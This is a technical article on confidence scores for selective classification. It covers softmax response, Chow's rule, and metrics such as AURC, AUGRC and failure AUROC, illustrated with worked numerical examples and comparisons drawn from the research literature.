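# Confidence scores for detecting a classifier's mistakes: softmax response, ensembles and other approaches compared

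## What a confidence score does

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. It might sort photographs by animal species, or loan applications into "will repay" and "will default". Many classifiers are neural networks, and even good classifiers make mistakes. A confidence score is a number attached to each prediction that lets a user rank predictions from most to least reliable. The user can then accept the highest-ranked predictions and reject the lowest, which usually means passing them to a person or to a slower, more expensive model. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bank. A loan officer who is unsure about an application asks for more documents or consults an outside expert, and a model that can reject would similarly pass on doubtful applications for further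 review.

In selective classification, also called classification with a reject option, a confidence score determines which of a classifier's predictions are accepted. Swapping one score for another on a trained network doesn't change its predictions, so the total number of mistakes stays the same. The swap changes how many of those mistakes are among the accepted predictions.

### From logits to a decision

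For an input $x$, a neural classifier with $K$ classes outputs $K$ raw numbers, one per class. These are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Suppose a network that sorts photographs into cat, dog and fox produces logits of 4, 2 and 1 for one photograph. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7, so the softmax outputs are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the network predicts "cat". The simplest confidence score $g(x)$ is the largest softmax output, here 0.84. It is called softmax response, or maximum softmax probability in many papers.

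The user also picks a threshold $t$, accepts the prediction if $g(x) \ge t$, and rejects it otherwise. With $t = 0.8$, the user accepts this "cat" prediction. The classifier also predicts "cat" for a second photograph with logits 2, 1.5 and 0.5, but the softmax outputs are 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12, so the user rejects that prediction.

### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the fraction of inputs whose prediction the user accepts. Selective risk is the error rate among the accepted predictions. If $h(x)$ is the predicted class and $y$ the true one, coverage is $P(g(x) \ge t)$ and selective risk is $P(h(x) \ne y \mid g(x) \ge t)$.

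Here are ten invented predictions in order of score, three of them wrong. Each row gives the coverage and selective risk for a threshold set at that row's score.

| Score | Prediction | Coverage | Wrong / accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0 / 1 | 0% |
| 0.97 | right | 20% | 0 / 2 | 0% |
| 0.95 | right | 30% | 0 / 3 | 0% |
| 0.91 | wrong | 40% | 1 / 4 | 25% |
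| 0.88 | right | 50% | 1 / 5 | 20% |
| 0.82 | right | 60% | 1 / 6 | 16.7% |
| 0.74 | right | 70% | 1 / 7 | 14.3% |
| 0.66 | wrong | 80% | 2 / 8 | 25% |
| 0.58 | right | 90% | 2 / 9 | 22.2% |
| 0.45 | wrong | 100% | 3 / 10 | 30% |

Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. At its right-hand end, the user accepts every prediction, so the risk is the classifier's ordinary error rate, 30% here, whichever confidence score is used. Stricter thresholds usually lower the risk, but *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) notes that they don't always. In the table, going from seven accepted predictions to four raises the risk from 14.3% to 25%, because the three rejected predictions are all correct.

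A perfect ranking would put the three wrong predictions last. Its selective risk would be zero up to 70% coverage, then 12.5%, 22.2% and 30% at 80%, 90% and 100% coverage. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives the general bound for any classifier. If its overall accuracy is $a$, the best possible accuracy on accepted predictions is 1 up to coverage $a$, and $a/c$ at any higher coverage $c$.

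The user sets the threshold on held-out data, which is data not used in training. To accept 80% of inputs, the user sets it at the 20th percentile of the held-out scores. A user who wants to set a target error rate instead can use the method in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017), which searches for a threshold and attaches a statistical guarantee to it. The paper tests the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that misclassified about 6.5% of its validation photographs. For a target error of 1% and a guarantee that holds with probability 99.9%, the method accepted 78.6% of fresh test photographs, and 0.92% of the accepted predictions were wrong.

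### Ranking and calibration

Nothing in the table depends on the scores except their order. Square them all, and 0.99 becomes 0.98, 0.45 becomes 0.20, and the threshold of 0.74 becomes 0.55; the same seven predictions pass. In general, for any strictly increasing function $\varphi$,

$$g(x) \ge t \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \varphi(g(x)) \ge \varphi(t),$$

so $g$ and $\varphi(g)$ have the same risk-coverage curve. Geifman and El-Yaniv rely on this when they defend softmax response against the complaint that softmax outputs only look like probabilities. A score that ranks well is enough for rejecting, even if its values mean nothing in themselves.

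Calibration is a different property, which depends on the score's actual values. A score is calibrated if 90% of the predictions with score 0.9 are right, and likewise for every other value. A score can have either property without the other. A classifier that is right 70% of the time and gives every prediction a score of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but its score is useless for choosing which predictions to reject. A score of 0.51 on every right prediction and 0.50 on every wrong one ranks them perfectly, but is badly calibrated whenever the classifier is much better than a coin toss.

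A strictly increasing rescaling can repair calibration without changing the ranking. Suppose a network gives 100 predictions a score of 0.95 and 80 of them are right, and gives another 100 a score of 0.75 and 60 of those are right. Rescaling 0.95 to 0.80 and 0.75 to 0.60 makes the scores calibrated. But a user who wants 50% coverage accepts the same 100 higher-scoring predictions before and after, and 20 of them are wrong. A rescaling that merges different scores into one value is not strictly increasing, and it loses part of the ranking. Temperature scaling, a common repair that divides all logits by a constant, is not quite a rescaling of the softmax response and can reorder some inputs, though Rabanser and Papernot found that its effect on selective classification was small.

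Calibrated scores are useful when the user wants to derive the threshold from costs. If a wrong answer costs ten times as much as a human review, and a right answer costs nothing, the user should accept a prediction only when its chance of being wrong is below one in ten. A threshold of 0.9 implements that rule only if predictions with a score of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. Even then, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the exact probability makes no difference to the decision once it is known to lie above the threshold.

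### Inputs unlike the training data

People also use confidence scores to detect inputs that differ from anything in the training data. This task, called out-of-distribution detection, overlaps with finding mistakes but is not the same. A digit classifier may mistake a sloppy 4 for a 9, even though a sloppy 4 is an ordinary input for it. An image classifier may label an oddly lit photograph correctly, even if the photograph is unlike the training data. If a digit classifier is given a letter of the alphabet, none of its possible labels is correct.

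Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested softmax response separately on detecting wrong predictions and detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Their digit classifier's average softmax response was 86% on its wrong predictions, 92% on images of printed letters and 91% on random noise. Softmax response was higher for a random right prediction than for a random wrong one 97% of the time, but higher for a random digit than for a random letter only 85% of the time.

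An average score of 86% on wrong predictions does not by itself show that softmax outputs mislead when read as probabilities, though Hendrycks and Gimpel present such averages as evidence that they do. Even if the scores are accurate probabilities, about ten of every 100 predictions scored 0.9 will be wrong, and the average score on those ten will be 0.9. The noise result is stronger evidence that the outputs mislead.

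### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow, an engineer working on machines that read printed characters, asked in 1957 which inputs such a machine should refuse to read, and returned to the question in 1970. The answer, now known as Chow's rule, is to accept an input if the true probability of its most likely class reaches a threshold, and to reject it otherwise. No other way of rejecting the same fraction of inputs leaves fewer errors. Ashok Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints both papers.

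The proof is an exchange argument. Write $q(x)$ for the true probability that the prediction on input $x$ is right.

1. Let $A^*$ be the set of inputs with $q(x) \ge t$, where $t$ gives the desired coverage $c$. Let $A$ be any other set of inputs with the same coverage.
2. Since the coverages match, the inputs in $A^*$ but not in $A$ have the same total probability, say $m$, as the inputs in $A$ but not in $A^*$.
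3. The inputs found only in $A^*$ each have an error probability of at most $1 - t$, so they contribute at most $m(1-t)$ to the errors. The inputs found only in $A$ each have an error probability above $1 - t$, so they contribute at least $m(1-t)$.
4. The two sets share everything else. Accepting $A$ therefore gives at least as many errors as accepting $A^*$, and dividing both by the same $c$ shows that its selective risk is at least as high.

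This works at every coverage. If many inputs have exactly $q(x) = t$, the user accepts a random share of them to reach coverage $c$. If the softmax outputs were the true class probabilities, the largest one would equal $q(x)$, and sorting by softmax response would give the lowest possible selective risk at every coverage. Changing the predictions would not lower the risk further, since predicting the most probable class already makes $q(x)$ as large as possible.

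Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, extended the result to any fixed classifier, including a bad one, and to mistakes of unequal severity. Ranking by expected loss is best whether the user sets a penalty for rejection, a maximum selective risk or a minimum coverage. They also showed that a score need only preserve this order, so true probabilities are sufficient but not necessary for softmax response to be optimal.

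Even an optimal confidence score can fail to separate a classifier's errors from its correct predictions. Chow's 1970 paper gives an example with two equally common classes and a single measurement. One class is spread evenly over values from 0 to 1, the other over values from 0.5 to 2.5. Between 0.5 and 1 both classes are possible, but the narrower one is twice as likely, so predicting it is right two-thirds of the time. This overlap contains three-eighths of all inputs and all the errors, which make up one-eighth of all inputs. Rejecting the overlap removes the errors, but two-thirds of the rejected predictions were right. No score computed from the measurement could tell the right predictions from the wrong ones, because the measurement does not contain that information.

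### Why other scores exist

Chow's rule guarantees the best trade-off between errors and rejections when it uses the true class probabilities, but real networks do not output these. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off once the estimated probabilities contain errors.

The proof also suggests a way to detect when a network violates the condition. If softmax response equalled $q(x)$, each stricter threshold would drop the inputs most likely to be wrong, so selective risk could never rise as coverage fell, apart from chance variation in a finite sample. Cattelan and Silva show that it does rise for EfficientNet-V2-XL, an accurate classifier for ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs. With softmax response as the score, the network's selective risk stays above 5% at every coverage, and at low coverage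 it climbs as the user rejects more. A different formula applied to the same logits, with no retraining, reduced the error to 2% at 55.3% coverage, so the logits evidently contained enough information for a much better ranking than softmax response produced. Measurement is needed to find out how common such cases are, because a network can get its probabilities wrong and still get their order nearly right.

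### From character readers to deep networks

Chow assumed that the probabilities were known, and later work had to do without them. Garris and Wilson, in *Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems*, compared a threshold on the winning output of a character-reading network with a second network trained to accept or reject. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the term "selective classification" and studied the trade-off between risk and coverage with a finite training sample. They proved that if labels contain no noise and the user demands a guarantee of zero errors, the best rule accepts an input only when every candidate classifier that fits the training data agrees on the label, rather than when a score passes a threshold.

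Hendrycks and Gimpel then made softmax response the standard baseline for deep networks. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes their baseline as still hard to beat. In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the risk-coverage view to deep networks and named softmax response, noting that the method had been known informally among neural-network researchers for years.

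The alternatives fall into four families:

- Softmax and logit scores use only the outputs of one network on one pass, as softmax response does, or as the gap between the two largest logits does.
- Ensemble and dropout scores combine the outputs of several separately trained networks, or of several passes through one network with random units switched off.
- Learned scores come from training a network, or an extra part of one, to estimate whether a prediction is right or to abstain.
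- Feature-space distances measure how far the network's internal representation of an input lies from its representations of the training examples.

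## How the metrics judge a ranking

A risk-coverage curve shows in full how well a score ranks one classifier's predictions. A benchmark that compares dozens of scores needs a single number for each. Researchers can choose from several such metrics, which do not always rank the scores in the same order.

All the metrics below start from the $N$ test predictions, sorted from most to least confident. Let $E_k$ be the number of wrong predictions among the first $k$. The classifier's error rate is $e = E_N/N$ and its accuracy is $acc = 1 - e$.

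### Metrics at one operating point

Someone who already knows what coverage or accuracy an application needs can read the answer off the curve. The risk at a fixed coverage of $k/N$ is

$$R_k = \frac{E_k}{k},$$

and the largest coverage at a required accuracy $a$ is the largest $k/N$ for which $R_k \le 1 - a$. In the earlier table of ten predictions, the largest coverage at 85% accuracy is 70%, even though the accepted predictions fall short of 85% accuracy at 40%, 50% and 60% coverage.

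Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, recommend these metrics when the application sets the constraint. In their comparison, EfficientNet-V2-XL had higher accuracy and a better area under the curve than another network, ViT-B/32-SAM. But EfficientNet-V2-XL's selective risk never fell to 5% with softmax response, while ViT-B/32-SAM exceeded 95% accuracy at every coverage below 50%.

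Coverage read off the test curve is slightly optimistic, because the threshold was chosen using the same test labels. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules from mass spectra, instead sets the threshold with Geifman and El-Yaniv's guaranteed-risk method. It then reports coverage on held-out evaluation data and checks that the risk there stays within the target.

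### Metrics over all thresholds

Failure AUROC is the probability that a random correct prediction has a higher score than a random wrong one, with a tie counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(g_{\text{right}} > g_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac12 P(g_{\text{right}} = g_{\text{wrong}}).$$

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is based on pairs of test examples, one that the classifier got right and one that it got wrong. It is the share of these pairs in which the example the classifier got right has the higher confidence score. A random score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

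Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, proposed the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, which averages the selective risk over all ranks:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac1N \sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k.$$

Lower is better, but even a perfect ranking has an AURC above zero, because the errors enter once coverage exceeds the accuracy. With all errors in the last places,

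$$\text{AURC}^* = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{E_N} \frac{i}{N - E_N + i} \approx e + (1-e)\ln(1-e).$$

Geifman and colleagues' network had an error rate $e$ of 29% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and its $\text{AURC}^*$ was 0.048. A random ranking has an expected AURC equal to $e$, because the accepted predictions then have an expected error rate of $e$ at every coverage. An AURC of about 0.05 can therefore come from a perfect confidence score on a classifier that is wrong 30% of the time, or from a useless one on a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time.

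Two adjusted versions try to remove this dependence on the classifier. Geifman and colleagues subtract the unavoidable part to get excess AURC. Cattelan and Silva also divide by what a random score would get, so that normalized AURC is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 on average for a random one:

$$\text{excess AURC} = \text{AURC} - \text{AURC}^*, \qquad \text{normalized AURC} = \frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}^*}{e - \text{AURC}^*}.$$

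Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, replaced the selective risk with the generalized risk $G_k = E_k/N$, which divides by all inputs instead of the accepted ones. This is the chance that a random input gets a wrong prediction that the user accepts. The area under its curve, by the trapezoidal rule and with $G_0 = 0$, is

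$$\text{AUGRC} = \frac1N \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{G_{k-1} + G_k}{2}.$$

It lies between 0 and ½, and lower is better.

### How much one error adds

Both areas are sums over the errors, so it is possible to work out what each error contributes. A wrong prediction at rank $r$ is among the first $k$ predictions for every $k$ from $r$ to $N$. It adds $1/k$ to each of those selective risks, so its total contribution to AURC is

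$$\frac1N \sum_{k=r}^{N} \frac1k.$$

The same error adds $1/N$ to every generalized risk from $G_r$ onwards. The trapezoidal rule counts half of the first step, so the contribution to AUGRC is

$$\frac{N - r + \frac12}{N^2},$$

which falls by the same amount with each step down the ranking. (The appendix of Traub and colleagues prints $N - r - 1$ in the numerator. That is a slip, since a plain sum over the thresholds gives $N - r + 1$.)

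For large $N$, a mistake at rank $r$ adds about $(-\ln u)/N$ to AURC and $(1 - u)/N$ to AUGRC, where $u = r/N$.

| Position of the error | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| top 1% mark | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| top 10% mark | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| middle | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 90% mark | 0.11 | 0.10 |

AURC and AUGRC give nearly the same weight to predictions at the bottom of the ranking. Towards the top, the AURC weight grows without limit, while the AUGRC weight approaches 1. The most confident tenth of predictions receives 33% of the total weight in AURC and 19% in AUGRC.

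A single label can therefore change AURC a great deal. Suppose a classifier makes 500 errors on 10,000 photographs and its confidence score ranks all the errors last. Its AURC is 0.00127 and its AUGRC is 0.00125. If the most confident prediction also counts as wrong, perhaps because someone mislabelled the photograph, AURC rises by 0.00098 (77%) and AUGRC by 0.0001 (8%).

### Two groups of metrics

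AUGRC has an exact relationship with failure AUROC:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC}) \cdot acc \cdot (1 - acc) + \tfrac12 (1 - acc)^2.$$

Traub and colleagues prove this with integrals, but there is a shorter proof. Averaging over all coverages is equivalent to setting the threshold at the score of a randomly drawn prediction. If we draw two predictions independently and use the second one's score as the threshold, AUGRC is the probability that the first is wrong and accepted, again with ties counting half.

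1. Suppose the second prediction is right. The chance of a wrong first and a right second is $(1 - acc) \cdot acc$, and the wrong one then has the higher score with probability $1 - \text{AUROC}$.
2. Suppose the second prediction is wrong too. Both are wrong with probability $(1 - acc)^2$, and by symmetry the first has the higher score half the time.

Adding the two cases gives the formula. (Traub and colleagues also describe AUGRC in words, as the chance that two random predictions are both wrong or that one is wrong and outranks a right one. That chance is twice the AUGRC, since either of the two can be the wrong one.)

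For a fixed classifier, $acc$ is constant, so AUGRC is a decreasing linear function of AUROC, and the two metrics rank any set of scores in the same order. AURC, excess AURC and normalized AURC also agree with one another, because $e$ and $\text{AURC}^*$ depend only on the number of errors. Post-hoc scores leave the predictions unchanged, so their ranking can change only when we switch from one group of metrics to the other, or to a metric at a single operating point.

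AUGRC therefore can't independently confirm an AUROC result. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of rejection in rare-disease diagnosis, makes this point and reports that the identity held to within 0.00001 on its own runs. Results at a single operating point can still favor a different score than AUROC and AUGRC do. In one of the study's comparisons, AUROC and AUGRC were better for one score, while the result at a 10% operating point was better for the other by 8.2 percentage points, though the study treats the difference as unresolved.

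### An example with 20 predictions

Suppose a classifier makes 20 predictions, 3 of them wrong. Score A puts the errors at ranks 2, 19 and 20, and score B puts them at ranks 12, 13 and 14.

Pairing each of the 17 correct predictions with each of the 3 errors gives 51 pairs. Score A ranks one correct prediction above its first error and all 17 above each of the other two, so it orders 35 pairs correctly. Score B ranks 11 correct predictions above each error, so it orders 33 correctly. The three errors add 18.5/400, 1.5/400 and 0.5/400 to A's AUGRC, and 8.5/400, 7.5/400 and 6.5/400 to B's. A's error at rank 2 alone adds 0.130 to its AURC, more than B's three errors combined add to B's.

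| Metric | Score A | Score B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure AUROC | 0.686 | 0.647 | A |
| AUGRC | 0.051 | 0.056 | A |
| AURC | 0.138 | 0.074 | B |
| Excess AURC | 0.122 | 0.059 | B |
| Normalized AURC | 0.907 | 0.438 | B |
| Risk at 50% coverage | 10% | 0% | B |
| Risk at 80% coverage | 6.25% | 18.75% | A |
| Largest coverage at 95% accuracy | 5% | 55% | B |
| Largest coverage at 90% accuracy | 90% | 60% | A |

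The two risk-coverage curves cross at 60% coverage. B has the lower risk from 10% to 55% coverage, and A has the lower risk from 65% to 95%, so no single number can show which score is better for every user. A is barely better than a random ranking by normalized AURC, but it is clearly the right choice for a user who wants to reject only the worst tenth of predictions.

### When a method changes the classifier

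Ensembles and many learned scores change the predictions as well as the ranking. The systems being compared then differ in accuracy, and the metrics within each group no longer agree.

Two more systems, C and D, make 20 predictions each. C makes only one error, at rank 13. D shares B's errors at ranks 12, 13 and 14 and makes two more, at ranks 19 and 20.

| Metric | B (3 errors) | C (1 error) | D (5 errors) |
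|---|---|---|---|
| Failure AUROC | 0.647 | 0.632 | 0.840 |
| Normalized AURC | 0.438 | 0.468 | 0.199 |
| Excess AURC | 0.059 | 0.022 | 0.042 |
| AURC | 0.074 | 0.025 | 0.082 |
| AUGRC | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.061 |

C is best by AURC, excess AURC and AUGRC. It is worst by failure AUROC and normalized AURC, because its one error sits in the middle of the ranking and those metrics don't account for the errors that C avoided. D makes the same mistakes as B and two more, so it is strictly worse, but the extra errors are easy to detect. They raise failure AUROC from 0.647 to 0.840 and improve excess AURC and normalized AURC, so only plain AURC and AUGRC rate D below B.

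Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) warned in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that a method can get a high AUROC by damaging the classifier, if the errors this adds are easy to detect. Reporting accuracy next to AUROC reveals the damage but leaves the reader to decide how to weigh the two. Jaeger and colleagues chose AURC as the main metric for their benchmark because it combines both in one number.

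The combined metrics can also mislead, because an accurate model can score well on them even if its confidence doesn't separate right predictions from wrong ones. Galil and colleagues imagine two models that predict share prices. The first is right 95% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.95. The second is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is always 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. The second ranks its predictions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1 against 0.5. But the first has a much better AURC, 0.05 against 0.23, and, by the identity above, a better AUGRC, 0.025 against 0.18. An investor who needs 99% accuracy can use the second model for 40% of shares but can't use the first for any. An investor who needs only 95% accuracy can use the first for every share.

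AURC and AUGRC are suited to choosing between whole systems. To judge only how well a score ranks a classifier's errors, failure AUROC and normalized AURC are suitable, as long as the classifier's accuracy is reported too.

### Five requirements, and the case for AURC

Traub and colleagues proposed AUGRC after setting out five requirements for a metric that covers all thresholds:

1. Task alignment: the metric should depend on both the classifier's performance and the quality of the ranking.
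2. Monotonicity: if either of these improves while the other stays fixed, the metric should improve.
3. Ranking interpretability: the metric should measure ranking quality by how far the order is from a perfect one, as AUROC does by counting pairs.
4. Flexibility in the score: the metric should work for any confidence score, including one that isn't a probability or doesn't come from the classifier.
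5. Flexibility in the error: the metric should allow measures of error other than right or wrong, for example in tasks that label every pixel of an image.

They find that AUGRC meets all five. Failure AUROC fails the first two because it ignores accuracy, and fails the fifth because it works only when every prediction is either right or wrong. AURC fails the second and third, and so do excess and normalized AURC, which are based on it. F1-AUC, a less common metric, gets worse as accuracy rises above about 56%, even with a perfect ranking.

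The case against AURC depends on what counts as a better ranking. Scores A and B illustrate its alleged failure of monotonicity: they have the same accuracy and A has the higher AUROC, but B has the better AURC. This is a fault only if AUROC is the right measure of ranking quality, which the third requirement comes close to assuming. AURC and AUGRC are both monotonic in a more basic sense, because each always improves when an error swaps places with a correct prediction ranked below it, or when an error is corrected without changing its rank. The metrics differ in how they weigh one such improvement against another.

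Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, defend AURC's heavy weight on confident errors. As the user raises the threshold, low-confidence errors are rejected early, while high-confidence ones tend to stay among the accepted predictions. If a hospital automates only the most confident tenth of its cases, an error near the top of the ranking will reach a patient, but one 90% of the way down won't. For such a user, AUGRC puts much of its weight on errors that don't matter.

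Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026), however, argue in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* that the order among highly confident predictions usually means little, so a metric should not depend so heavily on it. Label noise strengthens their argument. In one comparison by Traub and colleagues, the confident errors that determined the AURC result were ambiguous or mislabelled photographs.

AURC's weighting makes sense for low coverage and clean labels, but averaging over all coverages is an indirect way to serve a user who cares about a particular range. Galil and colleagues suggest averaging the selective risk over only the relevant coverages, and Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC. Either would make explicit which coverages matter to the user.

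### Why proper scoring rules mix ranking with calibration

Papers on uncertainty often report the negative log-likelihood or the Brier score instead. The negative log-likelihood is the average of $-\ln p$ over the test set, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the true class. The Brier score averages the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities.

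That property makes them a poor test of ranking alone. Consider the binary version of the Brier score, where $s$ is the confidence, $y$ is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the fraction right among all predictions with score $s$. Then

$$E[(s-y)^2] = E[(s-q)^2] + E[q(1-q)].$$

The first term on the right is calibration error. The second depends on accuracy and on how well the score separates correct predictions from incorrect ones. A method can improve the total by improving either term.

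The Brier score can be misleading for rejection, as the previous section's examples show. For a classifier that is right 70% of the time, a constant score of 0.7 has a Brier score of 0.21. A score of 0.51 on every right prediction and 0.50 on every wrong one has a Brier score of 0.243. Lower is better, so the constant score gets the better result even though it can't rank predictions and the other score ranks them perfectly. Rescaling can also improve the Brier score without changing the order of any two predictions. The earlier correction of 0.95 to 0.80 and 0.75 to 0.60 lowers it from 0.2225 to 0.20.

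Jaeger and colleagues also object that these rules, in their standard form, need a probability for each class, so they can't be used to compare scores such as distances in feature space.

### Ties

Many scores give several predictions the same value, especially exactly 0 or 1. The results of the formulas above then depend on how the software orders the tied predictions. Suppose the four most confident of 20 predictions have equal scores, and the only error is among them. AURC is 0.180 if the error happens to come first of the four in the file and 0.088 if it comes last.

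Jaeger and colleagues found this problem in the code that Geifman and colleagues released, which treated every tied prediction as a separate step. In another widely used implementation, the risk dropped to zero below the lowest coverage the score could reach, which favoured scores with many ties at the top. The code from Jaeger and colleagues adds a point to the curve only where the score changes, and extends the last risk value to zero coverage. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, uses the expected risk over all orderings of the tied predictions. In the example this gives an AURC of 0.126, whatever the order of the file.

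In *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, Kuboyama (2026) computes AUGRC by giving each tied prediction the average weight of the ranks its group occupies. Kuboyama also points out that replacing the trapezoidal rule with a plain sum adds $e/(2N)$ to AUGRC, where $e$ is the error rate and $N$ the number of predictions. This amount is the same for every score on one classifier, but it can reverse a comparison between classifiers. With 20 predictions, the trapezoidal rule gives 0.0200 for a classifier with four errors in the last four places and 0.0213 for one with a single error at rank 12, while the plain sum gives 0.0250 and 0.0225.

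AURC conventions also vary, and values from two papers are comparable only if their conventions match. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) uses the trapezoidal rule from a coverage of $1/N$ to 1 and divides by the width of that range. Score A would then get 0.141 instead of 0.138. The study trained five networks on different parts of the data and rescaled each one's confidences separately. It warns that an AURC computed on the pooled predictions can differ appreciably from the average of the five AURCs, because pooling mixes confidences on different scales.

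### Estimating AURC from a finite test set

A test set gives an estimate of the system's AURC on unlimited data. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) studies how good that estimate is and shows that the true AURC weights each error by $-\ln(1 - G)$, where $G$ is the fraction of all inputs with an equal or lower score. The usual formula, computed on $N$ test inputs, instead uses the weight $1/r + \dots + 1/N$, where $r$ is the error's rank by confidence and the most confident input has rank 1. Both sets of weights average exactly 1, so AURC is the ordinary error rate with more weight on confident errors and less on unconfident ones.

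The estimate is biased in general. The sample weights tend to be too high for unconfident predictions and too low for very confident ones. They are also least precise at the top, where they count most. The mean squared error of a weight is roughly

$$\frac{G}{N(1-G)+1}.$$

With 1,000 test inputs, the true weight of a prediction in the middle of the ranking is 0.69, and the typical error in estimating it is about 0.03. At the top 0.1% mark, the true weight is 6.9 and the typical error is about 0.7.

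Zhou and colleagues prove that the estimate as a whole converges at a rate of $\sqrt{\ln N / N}$ (the abstract gives a faster rate because it misplaces the root). The bound on the error shrinks about eightfold when the test set grows from 1,000 to 100,000 inputs. They also drew batches of 8 to 1,024 examples from photographs and product reviews and compared each batch's estimate with the AURC of the full test set. The usual estimate approached the full-set AURC as the batches grew. The SELE score, which Franc and colleagues had proposed as an alternative that is easier to optimise, stayed well below the full-set AURC, and twice the SELE score was usually above it.

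Comparing confidence scores can also require many labels. To find which of two classifiers is more accurate, one needs labels only for the inputs where their predictions differ. This shortcut doesn't work for two scores on the same classifier, because the predictions are identical and any error can affect which score has the better AUGRC. With 10,000 test images, Kuboyama had to read between 68% and 91% of the labels to identify the best score with certainty. Accepting any score whose AUGRC was within 0.0005 of the best reduced this to between 50% and 67%.

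## Scores from the softmax output and the logits

The confidence scores that take the least computation need only one pass through one trained network and a short calculation on its outputs. Six are in common use. In the formulas below, each input's classes are numbered from the largest logit to the smallest, so $z_1$ and $p_1$ belong to the predicted class and $z_2$ and $p_2$ to the runner-up.

| Score | Formula |
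|---|---|
| Softmax response | $p_1$ |
| Softmax margin | $p_1 - p_2$ |
| Negative entropy | $\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$ |
| Negative Gini index | $\sum_k p_k^2 - 1$ |
| Maximum logit | $z_1$ |
| Logit margin | $z_1 - z_2$ |

Entropy measures how evenly the softmax output spreads probability over the classes. The Gini index, $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, is the chance that two labels drawn at random from that distribution differ. Both are high when the network is unsure, so their negatives serve as confidence scores.

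Cattelan and Silva point out that the two variants of DOCTOR, a 2021 method for detecting misclassifications, are equivalent to the Gini index and softmax response when the method has access only to the network's outputs. The first variant rejects an input when $1 - \sum_k p_k^2 > \gamma \sum_k p_k^2$, for a constant $\gamma$ that the user picks. It therefore accepts when $\sum_k p_k^2 \ge 1/(1+\gamma)$, which is a threshold on the Gini index. The second variant rejects when $1 - p_1 > \gamma p_1$, so it accepts when $p_1 \ge 1/(1+\gamma)$, which is softmax response with a threshold. DOCTOR's paper nonetheless reported different results for the second variant and softmax response. Cattelan and Silva suspect numerical imprecision, since the paper computed its ROC curves from a limited number of thresholds, which it parametrized differently for the two scores.

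### Where the scores disagree

With only two classes, every score in the table except the maximum logit gives the same ranking, because each is an increasing function of $p_1$. With three or more classes, the rankings can differ. Kuboyama illustrates this with two images whose softmax outputs are (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) and (0.55, 0.23, 0.22).

| Score | First image | Second image | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
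| Softmax response | 0.60 | 0.55 | first |
| Softmax margin | 0.21 | 0.32 | second |
| Negative entropy | −0.720 | −1.000 | first |
| Negative Gini index | −0.488 | −0.596 | first |

If the outputs are the true class probabilities, Chow's rule ranks the first image higher, so the margin ranks the images in the wrong order. The margin is useful when the small probabilities are unreliable, because it ignores every class after the runner-up.

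The logit margin equals $\ln(p_1/p_2)$, so it can be computed from the softmax outputs too. It is 0.43 for the first image and 0.87 for the second, which ranks them in the same order as the softmax margin. If the top two classes hold all the probability, then $p_1 = 1/(1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_2)})$, so the logit margin gives the same ranking as softmax response. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) treats both scores as approximations to a likelihood-ratio test, which the Neyman–Pearson lemma proves optimal for telling two hypotheses apart. *One Score, Two Decisions* notes that this analysis shows a top-two score is optimal when the probability concentrates on the two leading classes, but gives no way to test whether it does.

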